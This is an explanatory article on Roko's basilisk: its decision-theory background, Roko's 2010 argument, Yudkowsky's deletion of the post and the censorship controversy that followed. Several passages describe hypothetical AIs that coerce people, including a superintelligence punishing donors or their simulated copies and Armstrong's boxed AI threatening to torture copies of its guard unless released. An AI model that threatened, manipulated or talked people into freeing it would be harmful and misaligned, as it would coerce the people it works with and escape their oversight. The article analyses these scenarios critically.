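# Roko's basilisk and threats to punish simulated copies of people

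## What ideas does the argument depend on?

Roko's basilisk is the argument that a future superintelligence (a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human at almost every mental task) would punish people who knew it was possible and did not help create it. A user called Roko posted the argument in July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog about human rationality. It is named after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because hearing the argument would supposedly put a person in danger.

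The argument depends on ideas that were familiar to regular LessWrong readers in 2010 but not to most other people. Some come from academic decision theory, and others from Eliezer Yudkowsky's plans for a benevolent AI.

### LessWrong and the hope for a friendly AI

From November 2006, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson were the main writers of Overcoming Bias, a group blog on rationality. In February 2009, Yudkowsky's posts there became the starting material for LessWrong. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he had turned to teaching rationality because his AI safety research was going more slowly than he wanted, and he hoped to train people who could take part in it.

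He did that research at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was founded in July 2000 according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*. The Institute's main aim was to lower the risk that an "intelligence explosion" would end in catastrophe. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) traces the idea of such an explosion to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, and would then far surpass human intelligence. In *Singularity Summit* (2010), published a few weeks before Roko's post, a writer for the charity evaluator GiveWell reported that followers had asked several times what a donation to the Institute was worth. Donations matter to Roko's argument because the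 punishment he imagined was for people who could have given and did not.

Yudkowsky hoped that someone would build a "friendly" superintelligence before anyone built a careless one. Part of the difficulty was choosing its goals. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gave the example of an AI that learns to make humans smile and ends up tiling the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He did not trust programmers, himself included, to write a short list of moral principles, since they might get the list wrong and leave humanity with no way to undo the mistake. He proposed that the AI instead pursue what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer, which he called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

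In his essay on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for one of two boxes because he believes the diamond is inside. It is in the other box, so giving Fred the one he asked for would follow his words without helping him. Fred's "volition" is what he would ask for if he knew the facts. CEV extends this idea to everybody, and to moral growth as well as factual knowledge. The AI would work out where people's improved wishes agree and act on that agreement, but it would need much less agreement to refrain from doing something than to do it. Yudkowsky meant CEV only as a starting point, which humanity's extrapolated wishes could then replace with a better scheme. He also wrote in the essay that parts of it had gone out of date in two days.

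In Roko's argument, the punisher was supposed to be this benevolent AI, not a hostile machine that had escaped its makers. CEV also calls for an AI that models people closely. Yudkowsky supposed that the AI might work from a complete readout of a person's brain state.

### Newcomb's problem

The decision theory starts from a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A person faces two boxes and may take box B alone or both. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor with an excellent record has already guessed the person's choice. She put the million in box B if she expected the person to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the person to take both. Nothing the person does now can change what is in box B.

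| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose, as Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, do, that the predictor is right 99% of the time. Someone who takes box B alone then finds the million with probability 0.99, and someone who takes both finds it with probability 0.01. The expected values are:

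- box B alone: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Taking one box looks ninety times better. With these sums, it still comes out ahead if the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate, which is barely better than a coin toss.

Causal decision theorists reject this calculation. They hold that one should choose the act with the best expected effects, and the choice has no effect on box B, whose contents are already fixed. If *p* is the probability that box B is full, taking it alone is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so causal decision theorists take both, even though people who do so usually get only $1,000. On this view, the 99% figures show only that the choice is evidence of what box B contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's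 *Causal Decision Theory* describes taking one box as "auspicious" without being "efficacious", meaning that it is a good sign that the box is full but does not cause it to be full.

The basilisk argument depends on logical decision theory, a family of rules (timeless, updateless and functional decision theory) that take into account how one's choice is correlated with accurate predictions or copies of it. LessWrong's readers had met the timeless version in Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). He asked them to imagine one calculator on Mars and another on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Anyone who sees 56,088 on the Martian display knows that the Venusian one shows the same number, even though no signal has passed between them, because both displays depend on the same arithmetic.

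Yudkowsky argued that a decision is the output of a computation, and that people should choose as though they were determining that output everywhere the computation runs, including in simulations. A reliable predictor has in effect already worked through the same computation, so she very probably filled box B if the reasoning leads to taking only that box, and left it empty if the reasoning leads to taking both. The logical decision theorist therefore compares an expected $990,000 for taking one box with $11,000 for taking both, and takes one.

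Functional decision theory doesn't treat every correlation as a reason to act. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a lesion that makes people love smoking and nearly always gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Smokers get cancer more often, but quitting protects nobody, so someone who follows the theory smokes. Unlike Newcomb's predictor, the lesion contains no model of her reasoning. In Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), the predictor is a superintelligence from another galaxy, so the forum's readers were used to picturing a very powerful mind that rewards people according to what it predicts they will do.

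### A prisoner's dilemma against oneself

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each player receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the other player receives nothing. Each player gets $1,000 more by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect for that reason, each receives $1,000 instead of $1,000,000.

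Suppose the other player is an exact copy of oneself, in a separate room and facing the same choice. A causal decision theorist still defects, because her move has no effect on what happens in the other room. Her copy reasons the same way, and both leave with $1,000. A logical decision theorist notices that the two moves must match, so either both players cooperate or both defect. She prefers the first outcome, so she cooperates. In 1979 the philosopher David Lewis pointed out that this is Newcomb's problem with the copy's move in place of the contents of box B. The sums in the table are the same as in Newcomb's problem.

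The two players need not be exactly alike. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) consider a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. They advise cooperating even if the opponent makes the same move only 90% of the time, since cooperating is worth 1.8 on average and defecting 1.2.

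Douglas Hofstadter extended the idea from copies to people who merely think alike, and called it superrationality. Oesterheld retells his game in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*. Twenty people receive the same letter, saying that they think in similar ways. Each may cooperate, which gives every other player $2, or defect, which gives the defector $5. Each player gets $38 if everyone cooperates, but only $5 if everyone defects. Oesterheld thinks a player should cooperate, because their own choice is good evidence of what the other nineteen will do. This leaves open how closely real people's reasoning is correlated, and he doubts that the idea has much bearing on dealings between people on Earth, who usually have better evidence about one another.

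This leads to the idea of acausal cooperation, in which agents who cannot affect each other physically cooperate by reasoning about what the other would do. Nobody sends a message or enforces a contract. Each agent does its part because it has worked out that the other does so on the same condition. According to an Alignment Forum article on the basilisk, such agents could in principle cooperate across great distances in space or time. Roko's argument needed cooperation across time because its two parties were a person alive in 2010 and an AI that did not exist yet. According to the same article, timeless decision theory yields cooperation only if both players follow it and have common knowledge that they do.

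Exact copies of people are still hypothetical. A simulated copy is a computation that reproduces a particular person's mind closely enough to think and feel as they would. An upload is a simulated copy made from a person's brain and meant to continue that person's life, though philosophers dispute whether an upload could do that.

### Promises, offers and threats

Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss a puzzle about keeping one's word, which they take from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man is dying in the desert. A driver will take him to the city if he agrees to pay her $1,000 once they arrive. She cannot make him pay, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether he is lying. Once he is safe in the city, a causal decision theorist has nothing to gain by paying. He knows this beforehand, so he cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves him in the desert. Someone who follows functional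 decision theory survives and pays the $1,000, because the driver's decision to take him depended on her judgment of whether he would pay.

The causal theorist could have saved himself with a commitment, which means binding oneself in advance to an act one might later have no reason to perform. He would have locked in the payment before the driver came along if someone had offered him a way to do it. Yudkowsky and Soares count it in favour of their theory that its followers need no such device, because they act as they would have wished to bind themselves to act.

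The driver's proposal is an offer, meaning a declared or predicted policy of making someone better off than a baseline if they comply. A threat is a declared or predicted policy of making someone worse off than a baseline unless they comply. Many writers on the basilisk call this "blackmail". The threatener is the agent who makes the threat, and the target is the person it is meant to influence. According to the Alignment Forum article, an agent that can commit to keeping a promise when it no longer benefits from doing so can also commit to carrying out a threat even if that leaves the agent worse off.

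### Where philosophers stand

Philosophers still disagree about all of these problems. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem* quotes Nozick's 1969 report that almost everyone he asked found the right answer obvious, but that they split almost evenly over which answer was right. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, covered 1,785 English-speaking philosophers, of whom 1,071 answered the question on Newcomb's problem. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 39% of those accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes, 31% towards taking one, and 31% gave some other answer. The 48 decision theorists who answered were less divided, with 73% favouring both boxes and 21% favouring one. The reasoning behind the basilisk therefore starts from a minority position in the field that studies Newcomb's problem most closely.

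Causal decision theorists answer the taunt that they end up poor by saying that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, and that missing such a reward does not discredit a rational person. Some grant that, before the predictor arrives, it would be wise to cultivate a disposition to take one box, but they still hold that the rational act is to take both once the boxes are on the table. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor rewards people for what they choose, not how they reach the choice, and that anyone is free to choose one box.

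Statisticians have methods for inferring what causes what, but nobody has a comparable method for working out which things depend logically on a given decision. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for functional decision theory. The difficulty doesn't arise in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor's correct understanding of the chooser's reasoning is part of the setup.

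## What did Roko argue in July 2010?

Roko made his argument in the second of two posts about what generous people lose by giving to charity. He published the first, *Public Choice and the Altruist’s Burden* (Roko, 2010), on 22 July. The second, "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", followed on 23 July, and Yudkowsky deleted it within hours. Its text survives in copies and quotations. RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* quotes the central passage. Volunteers write the wiki, and its editors are often scathing about LessWrong. The anthropologist Beth Singler cited a copy of the post on the same wiki in *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?* (2018).

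### The altruist's burden

Roko began the first post with markets, where customers pay people who make useful things, so even selfish people do useful work. Charity has no similar reward. Someone who gives away a fortune may help billions of strangers a little, but they don't pay her back, and her friends, partner and children lose money and attention that would have gone to them. Roko then applied public choice theory, the branch of economics that studies political decisions. It predicts that a small group with a lot at stake will fight harder than a large group whose members each have little at stake. He therefore expected the people closest to a donor to punish her for her generosity and the strangers to ignore her.

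His evidence was mostly personal. He wrote that his family and friends had pressured him and found him weird. He also knew of someone "vitally important" in the movement to reduce existential risks (threats of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) whose partner wanted them to do less of this work for the sake of the relationship. He did not name the person and asked readers not to guess. He cited experiments too, including one in which thoughts of romance made men spend more on conspicuous luxuries, but he considered each only a small amount of evidence.

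RationalWiki's editors later summarised this as several Singularity Institute donors having partners who threatened to leave them for giving away too much of the couple's money. Roko gave the example of only one person, and the quarrel he described was over how much that person took part in the work.

The post was also a reply to a user called multifoliaterose, who had argued that people would be happier if they gave a large share of their wealth to carefully chosen charities. Roko answered that people could already feel good about themselves more cheaply, by making a small donation and not thinking very hard about where it went. Some commenters doubted that altruism was the real cause of trouble at home. One said that partners resent anything that takes up time and money without including them. Another blamed the strangeness of futurist causes and thought that someone who gave to fight tuberculosis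 would not have this trouble. Roko admitted that the work was isolating. He wrote that believing the world was in grave danger, and that only a select group understood this, made people feel as though they were in a cult.

So a donor could give everything and suffer for it at home, or hold something back and leave the cause underfunded. In the second post, Roko offered a way out but also made the dilemma worse by adding a future AI that might punish the donor for holding back.

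### The threat

Roko supposed that the intelligence explosion would go well and leave one benevolent AI in charge of the world. Such an AI, he wrote, "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about existential risks and gave less than 100% of their disposable income to reducing them. Fear of punishment would make people give more, which would make the good outcome more likely. He thought an AI built to follow coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) might behave this way if it took acausal effects into account.

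Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. **A benevolent AI has reason to want its own creation to come sooner, or to be more likely.** In the central passage, Roko wrote about likelihood. The point about speed is prominent in RationalWiki's summary, which gives the reason that more than 150,000 people die every day and the AI could save them.
2. **Potential donors would give more if they expected punishment for giving too little.** Roko stated this directly. He added that the prospect had already given one person at the Singularity Institute nightmares.
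3. **The AI can commit itself to the punishment, and people who live before it can foresee this.** Roko stated this as a condition. His conclusion about CEV held only if the AI was "an acausal decision-maker".
4. **People who foresee the punishment are its natural targets.** Roko stated this too, and it is the step that gave the basilisk its name.
5. **The AI will therefore punish people who knew and held back.** Roko wrote that it "may" or "might". The certainty comes from later retellings.

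Decision theory enters at the third step. The AI cannot send a message to 2010 or change whether somebody donated then. But a donor in 2010 can try to predict what the AI will do. If she concludes that it will punish her for keeping her money, she has the same reason to pay as if it had threatened her directly. An AI that followed causal decision theory would regard her donation as settled and see no point in punishing her. An AI that followed a logical decision theory might reason that she is trying to predict its policy, and choose the policy with that in mind. The man in the desert reasons in a similar way when he pays his driver after he is safe. The most disputed point in the argument is whether such reasoning gives the AI a real reason to carry out the punishment.

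Roko's argument required a person to predict a superhuman mind. This is much harder than the prediction in Newcomb's problem, where a superhuman mind predicts a person, and it explains his fourth step. A threat that nobody expects cannot change anyone's behavior, so the AI would gain nothing by threatening people who had never thought about such things. People who had were better able to model the AI's reasoning, and so were better targets. Roko wrote that a worried donor might decide to give even more, but that the AI would be "even more likely" to want to punish somebody who thought like that.

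Roko knew this result was perverse. People who ignored existential risks in 2010 would enjoy a world of "fun and plenty" after the AI arrived, while many of those who had tried to help, perhaps the less generous half, would find it "a living hell". His own rule implied an even harsher outcome. A day earlier he had written that he knew of nobody who gave 99.5% of their disposable income to any charity, so a threshold of 100% would have condemned every donor he had heard of.

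He called this unjust, but thought a utilitarian would accept it. Utilitarians judge acts by their effect on everyone's total welfare. If the threat brought the AI forward by a single day, then by RationalWiki's figure it would save at least 150,000 lives, and a utilitarian would weigh those against the suffering of the punished donors. The argument has a gap, because CEV is not defined as utilitarian. It follows humanity's improved wishes, and it is far from obvious that those would include torturing the donors who had paid for the AI. Roko wrote only that the policy "seems to be" what CEV might do.

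Short retellings leave out much of this. Freethought Blogs' *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) counts at least four premises that are nearly unique to LessWrong, which are hard to fit into a news story. In The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*, Roko asks what people should do if they are certain that an all-powerful AI is coming, and the AI may punish them "for eternity" if they don't help it. In the passage that sets out the threat, Roko described a possibility and didn't say how long the punishment would last. RationalWiki's introduction extends the danger to people who "merely knew" that such an AI might come, but Roko limited it to those who also could have given more.

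### Did Roko write about simulated copies?

Many popular versions of Roko's basilisk involve copies of people. In his book *The AI Does Not Hate You*, quoted in West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026), Tom Chivers imagines a basilisk that will spare anyone who works to bring it about as fast as possible. For anyone else, it will make a perfect copy of their mind and torture the copy for billions of subjective years.

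Roko did not mention copies in the passage where he made the threat. He compared how two groups of people alive in 2010 would fare after the AI arrived, and the most natural reading is that he meant those same people, still living. He and his readers thought a superintelligence might arrive within their lifetimes, or at least that the possibility was worth worrying about.

In their paraphrase of the post, RationalWiki's editors say the AI might simulate donors to predict how they would behave, then punish the simulations to influence the originals. They explain that a donor may have died decades or centuries before the AI exists, leaving only a reconstruction of her to punish. Copies therefore extend the threat to people who will not live to see the AI. The five steps above do not require copies, and the only modelling of minds they involve is the donor's attempt to understand the AI.

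In a more elaborate version, the reader might already be one of the copies, living in a simulation of 2010 and about to be punished for what she does next. RationalWiki traces this version to an earlier post by someone else and notes that Roko did not use it.

### The idea before Roko's post

The earlier post was Stuart Armstrong's "The AI in a box boxes you", which appeared on LessWrong in February 2010. In it, a confined AI threatens to create and torture many copies of its guard unless the guard lets it out. It then points out that the guard may be one of the copies. Unlike Roko's AI, this one already exists and can speak to its target.

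According to RationalWiki, Armstrong came closer to Roko's argument in March, when he wrote about "acausal blackmail" as a consequence of timeless decision theory. He was drawing on Yudkowsky's description of the theory at a Singularity Institute workshop. RationalWiki also says that by July, people at the Institute, where Roko was then an intern, were discussing something like the basilisk among themselves.

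Roko's post is itself some of the best evidence that the worry predated it. He reported that one person at the Institute had been "severely worried" that CEV might punish people. That person cannot have got the worry from a post that Roko had not yet published, though they might have got it from him in conversation. He also wrote this before the scandal, when no one had much reason to argue about who was to blame for the idea. RationalWiki states that Roko did not originate it and suggests that it may have come from the AI-box experiment, a role-playing game in which one player, as the AI, tries to talk another into releasing it. This is only a guess, but the main ideas were on LessWrong months before Roko combined them.

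### The lottery ticket

The trick in the title was Roko's proposed escape, which would cost about as much as a lottery ticket. It relied on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which says that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality. Yudkowsky thought the interpretation was obviously correct. He also held that a person should regard the versions of herself in other branches as herself, even though she can never meet them.

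Before buying the ticket, the donor commits herself to giving all of the winnings to the cause. In almost every branch she loses the price of the ticket, but in a few she wins a fortune and gives it all away. Because she makes the same commitment in every branch, by Roko's reasoning she has kept her side of the bargain with the AI in all of them, including those where she had nothing to give. This also solves the problem from the day before, since in nearly all branches her family never misses the money because she never had it.

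A commenter asked Roko whether he was actually doing all this, and he answered "sure". The plan also involved acausal trades with unfriendly AIs in other branches, which popular versions of the story usually leave out.

Even for someone who accepts many worlds, there are difficulties. The outcome of the draw has to depend on quantum chance, or there may be no branch in which this particular ticket wins. The sums are also poor. Suppose that a ticket costs $1 and has a one in 100 million chance of winning $50 million. Averaged over all the branches, the cause receives:

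$50,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = $0.50

The donor could have given the whole dollar, or even her entire disposable income, which is what the AI was supposed to be demanding. An AI that punishes people to raise money would have little reason to spare her for giving an average of 50 cents. The trick works only if the AI judges her by what she has committed to do with a fortune and ignores how little the cause can expect to get from her. Someone could build such an AI, but the second step gives no reason to expect one.

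### An argument against building this AI

The lottery ticket was Roko's suggestion for individual donors. He also had one for the people planning the AI, which he stated most plainly in the comments under his post. David Gerard had objected that threats of torture would not bring in donations and would be more likely to produce a "bloodthirsty pitchfork-wielding mob" at the gates of the Singularity Institute. Roko replied, "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." He thought the Institute should replace CEV, the goal it proposed to give a friendly AI, with something that "can't use negative incentives" on people who work to reduce existential risk.

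So Roko was using the punishment as an objection to CEV. If an AI with this goal, reasoning acausally, would torture many of the people who helped create it, its designers had chosen the wrong goal. He was asking for a different design rather than opposing superintelligence altogether, and in his reply to Gerard he assumed that the Institute would keep trying to make a friendly AI.

Most people who have heard of the basilisk have heard the opposite, that Roko was telling them to help the AI or suffer. In 2015 Rob Bensinger, a LessWrong contributor, tried to work out how this had happened. He thought that people had confused a conditional with an argument. "If P, then Q" does not commit anyone to Q, because a person who finds Q unacceptable may use the conditional to argue against P. Here P is the building of an AI that follows CEV, and Q is the punishment of donors who held back:

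| | Roko's argument | The popular version |
|---|---|---|
| First step | If people build this AI, it may punish donors who held back. | If people build this AI, it will punish those who did not help. |
| Second step | That would be intolerable. | People are going to build it. |
| Conclusion | Do not build an AI of this design. | Help to build it, and avoid the punishment. |

Bensinger traced the popular version to RationalWiki, which had introduced the basilisk as an argument "used" to persuade people to adopt futurist beliefs or even donate money. He had never seen anyone cite a case of this. Journalists then repeated the claim, which made it look better supported than it was. Business Insider concluded that readers had better help the robots. Bensinger thought the mistake mattered because it turned a bad argument on somebody's blog into an attempt by the blog's owner to extort money. He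 presented his history as a reconstruction, and he also blamed the density of the post and the temptation to turn any strange idea into a familiar religious one. West Coast Stat Views was still doing this in July 2026, when it described the basilisk as just a story about a vengeful God casting people into hell.

Roko's replies in the comments support Bensinger on the main point. But the mistake was easy to make, because Roko described the punishment as an incentive to donate, considered giving more to escape it, and the solution in his title was a cheap way of satisfying the AI. A reader who saw the post but not the exchange with Gerard could reasonably have taken it for advice on how to please the AI. RationalWiki's article still contains both versions. Its opening presents the basilisk as a reason to support developing such an AI and compares it to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is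 prudent to believe in God in case he exists. Much further down, the article quotes Roko's proposal to replace CEV.

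## Why was the post deleted, and how did it become famous?

Yudkowsky answered Roko within hours, in a comment partly in capital letters. He began by quoting Roko's remark that somebody at the Singularity Institute had had terrible nightmares about the punishment. Then he called Roko an idiot and told him not to think "in sufficient detail" about superintelligences that might blackmail him, because only that could give them a motive to carry out the threat.

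The rest of the comment was more measured. Yudkowsky thought people should accept acausal deals that benefit both sides and ignore threats, which he considered obvious, although nobody had yet proved it from timeless decision theory. He thought any acausal bargain worth making could wait for a friendly AI, which would probably also cancel out the effects of real blackmail. He said he was banning the post because it might give people nightmares and might give "distant superintelligences" a motive to act on threats against anyone who had thought about them in enough detail. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to think about them that way knew the necessary detail, and he wasn't sure he did either.

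According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, Eliezer Yudkowsky deleted the post and all the discussion under it within four hours. In the notice he left, he wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers, and that this was reason enough to remove it even if everything in it was false, "which is hopefully the case". He told users to drop the topic and warned that he would ban any further comments on it.

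In some of the deleted comments, people complained that reading the post had put them in more danger. Others contained detailed refutations, so Yudkowsky also removed much of what might have reassured a worried reader.

### A name from science fiction

For some months LessWrong users called it "the Forbidden Post". Before the deletion, the user jimrandomh had compared the idea to the "basilisk" in David Langford's story "BLIT" (1988). In February 2011 another user, cousin_it, used the phrase "Roko's basilisk". RationalWiki dates the first real growth in Google searches for the phrase to late 2012, more than two years after the post.

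In Langford's story, a man called Robbo paints an image on a wall as an act of terrorism. The image kills whoever looks at it by forcing the brain into thoughts it cannot cope with. Yudkowsky later defended himself by writing that the people who spray these images on walls are the villains of the story, and that the good characters try to scrub them off. Unlike the image, which kills sceptics and believers alike, Roko's argument can frighten only someone who understands it and at least half accepts it, and most of the people who answered him on LessWrong did not.

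### Five years of deletions

Roko left LessWrong after the rebuke and deleted everything he had written there. He came back briefly in December 2010 and wrote that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas. He estimated the chance that he had harmed himself by thinking about them at about 1 in 500.

By then users had noticed that comments were disappearing. *Best career models for doing research?*, a LessWrong thread from the same month about doing academic work outside a university, drifted into an argument about the ban. One user had been puzzled that nobody replied to their only comment on the subject, then checked and found it gone. In that comment they had asked to be told if they had crossed a line, so that they could edit it. Another user found it creepy that even the people being censored didn't know. A third thought it was rude to delete good-faith comments without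 telling the people who wrote them how to revise them.

The ban also had defenders. In *Do you understand the math behind the Roko post deletion?*, one of them reported spending half an hour trying and failing to think of another topic with the same features. They offered to bet $500 against $50 that no other topic would be banned in the next 20 months, excluding cases such as spam, threats and stalking. Those odds make sense only for someone at least 91% sure. Someone later replied, "I should have taken this bet".

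The strangest protest came from a user called waitingforgodel, who described it in *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, posted on 10 December 2010. Seven weeks earlier, the user had vowed to raise existential risk by 0.0001% every time Yudkowsky censored a post or comment. Yudkowsky had since deleted something, and by the protester's own estimate, the risk had gone up 20 minutes later. The protester's method was to email conservatives in support of a law that would appeal to them and that he expected to damage the prospects of a friendly AI.

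A commenter worked out what this meant if the estimate was right. The world had about 6.79 billion people, so:

6,790,000,000 × 0.000001 = 6,790 deaths, on average

Another pointed out that the real figure would be far higher, because extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. Others doubted that the emails would do anything.

The protest resembled the threat in Roko's post because the protester had announced a commitment to cause harm unless another person changed his behavior. The protester denied that this was blackmail and compared it to a law that fines drivers $100 for not wearing a seat belt. Yudkowsky followed his own advice about threats and kept deleting. Other users voted the post down to a score of −75.

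Moderators kept deleting comments about the basilisk for years, leaving some pages full of deletion notices. About two and a half years after the original post, Yudkowsky opened an uncensored thread on Reddit, a much larger discussion site, for LessWrong users to argue about anything. He joined in and tried to give the basilisk an obscene new name, which did not catch on. The ban lasted until October 2015, when a page on the subject appeared on LessWrong's wiki and Rob Bensinger announced that people were free to discuss it. He added that moderators might still delete especially poor discussions.

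### Did Yudkowsky believe the argument?

Outsiders took the ban as a sign that Yudkowsky had deleted the post because he thought it was right. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor of RationalWiki's page on LessWrong wrote that the forum's leaders were protecting readers from an idea that became more likely to come true if people knew about it, and added, "Yes they really do believe that."

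Yudkowsky gave his own account on Reddit in 2014. He wrote that he had been shocked and indignant because Roko thought he had found an idea that would cause future AIs to torture people who knew about it, and had promptly put it on the public internet. Yudkowsky said it had never occurred to him that Roko was right about CEV. He had treated the post as one of many similar ideas and was afraid that an unknown one might work. Since none of them could benefit readers, he saw no reason to leave the post up. He admitted that shouting at Roko had been foolish, and that he should have made clear that he did not accept the argument.

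Yudkowsky wrote this account four years later, when he had a reputation to repair, so what he wrote in 2010 is better evidence. Much of it supports him. In the comment in capitals, the blackmailers are "distant superintelligences" and the friendly AI protects people from them, whereas in Roko's scenario the friendly AI itself did the punishing. Yudkowsky had therefore already moved on to a wider class of threats, as he later claimed. He also doubted that anyone knew enough to be blackmailed, which would be odd if he thought Roko's readers were now in danger. In December 2010, well before the national press took an interest, he wrote on LessWrong that Roko's post was "in fact, wrong" and that correctly programmed friendly AIs should not be a threat.

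Other parts of the 2010 comment are harder to reconcile with Yudkowsky's later account. He called the idea "a genuinely dangerous thought" and said he was using capitals because Roko had done something that might give superintelligences a stronger motive to do "extremely evil things". In the deletion notice, he said only that he hoped the argument was false. He did take the danger seriously, and a reader with no other evidence could fairly conclude this from what he wrote.

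He seems to have rejected Roko's argument while suspecting that a better version of it might exist. The critics were wrong about whether he accepted the argument, but close to right about his suspicion. The 2014 account also gives less weight to the nightmares, which were the first of his two reasons in the comment. In the deletion notice, he wrote that the harm to readers was a sufficient reason on its own.

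Some people have suggested that the outburst was a publicity stunt, arguing that an expert on rationality must have known a ban would draw attention to the post. Bensinger thought it much more likely that Yudkowsky had been angry and in a hurry. He also observed that Yudkowsky did not seem to have tried very hard to keep the idea secret.

### The case for deleting an idea

Yudkowsky was relying on the idea of an information hazard, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced for true information whose spread may cause harm, such as instructions for making a dangerous weapon. Yudkowsky stretched the term to cover an argument that he thought was false but that somebody might repair. He thought the probability that the argument worked was irrelevant, because spreading it had no benefit to weigh against the possible harm.

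This can be put in symbols. Let *q* be the probability that some version of the idea is dangerous, and *h* the harm it would then do to each reader. Suppose that *n* people will read about it if the post stays up, and *m* people if a moderator deletes it. The expected harm is:

- if the post stays up: *q* × *h* × *n*
- if a moderator deletes it: *q* × *h* × *m*

Yudkowsky was right that *q* doesn't affect which of these is larger. That depends only on whether *m* is smaller than *n*. If a ban brings in more readers than it keeps out, it increases the expected harm, and the increase is larger when the idea is more dangerous.

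There is also a good case that the post had some benefit. If Roko had found a real flaw in CEV, its designers needed to know. One LessWrong user argued in 2010 that the censorship slightly raised the chance that someone would overlook the flaw when it mattered. The user also worried that the ban made the study of friendly AI look like a joke to academics outside the Institute.

Another problem with Yudkowsky's rule was that it applied to refutations too. He was reluctant when he finally explained on Reddit why he thought the basilisk failed, because a clever reader might use the explanation to repair the idea. He held back some of his other objections for the same reason. Someone who follows this rule can't reassure people who are already frightened or show outsiders that he has an answer.

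Bostrom had written that the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing and carry on as if it did not exist. LessWrong had plenty of experience of this. According to RationalWiki, users often posted far-fetched extensions of the site's favourite ideas, and other users voted nearly all of them down and forgot them.

### Why the ban drew attention

The ban is a standard example of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something makes more people look for it. The effect is named after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over an aerial photograph of her house made the photograph famous.

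At first, forum members mostly kept the post secret. People who had not seen it complained that those who had were refusing to share it. One user took this as a sign that the readers agreed with the ban, since otherwise they would have reposted the text everywhere. But new people learned of the post through each argument about the censorship. In *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, a newcomer who had been reading old threads wrote that they were now "extremely curious" about the basilisk. Several users talked them out of looking, at least for the time being, but another said the post was easy to find.

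The ban also made the idea more convincing, because readers could take Yudkowsky's reaction as evidence for it. Another user had read Roko's post when it appeared and hadn't taken it seriously. They became distressed only later, when they learned that it had been censored and concluded that people they respected must have seen a real danger in it.

Some users foresaw the problem. One argued in 2010 that nobody could say whether deleting a post made a hostile superintelligence more or less likely. The user added that a deletion might remove a tiny risk, but it made the community look paranoid, which would make it harder to persuade people. Yudkowsky eventually agreed that he had handled it badly. He told David Gerard that he should have said nothing in public and sent Roko a private message asking him to take the post down. Roko replied that he would have done so, and apologised for not having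 asked first.

The basilisk's fame doesn't show that censorship usually fails. A user called Houshalter, commenting on Bensinger's 2015 post, pointed out that nobody hears about the cases where it works. Perhaps it succeeds 99 times in 100 and the basilisk was the exception. Houshalter's example was Reddit's technology forum, where a program had removed every post about the carmaker Tesla for more than a year before anyone noticed. Another commenter had found a Reddit user who wrote for three years without realising that the site was hiding everything he posted. A sceptic answered that one very long case is little evidence of what usually happens, and that an active user would soon wonder why nobody replied.

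The thread about research careers offers some support for Houshalter's view. The user whose comment was deleted found out only because they suspected it and checked, and they didn't know whether other comments of theirs had been deleted too. The unannounced deletions on LessWrong seem to have caused little trouble until people who were already angry about the deletion of Roko's post began to check for them. A private message to Roko might not have worked, since many people had already read the post and the idea was not new at the Institute. But without the capitals in Yudkowsky's reply, outsiders would have had much less to quote.

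### RationalWiki and Slate

RationalWiki was the first site to cover the idea publicly. Its editors could write about the basilisk when LessWrong users could not, and for several years RationalWiki had the main account of what had happened. The editors say they wrote a separate article because LessWrong readers worried about the basilisk had begun to email them. In July 2012, the New York technology site BetaBeat covered the city's futurists, some of whom were still unwilling to talk about the basilisk out loud.

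RationalWiki's anonymous editor had already changed the story by turning an objection that most users had rejected into a secret doctrine of the whole community, with the ban as evidence.

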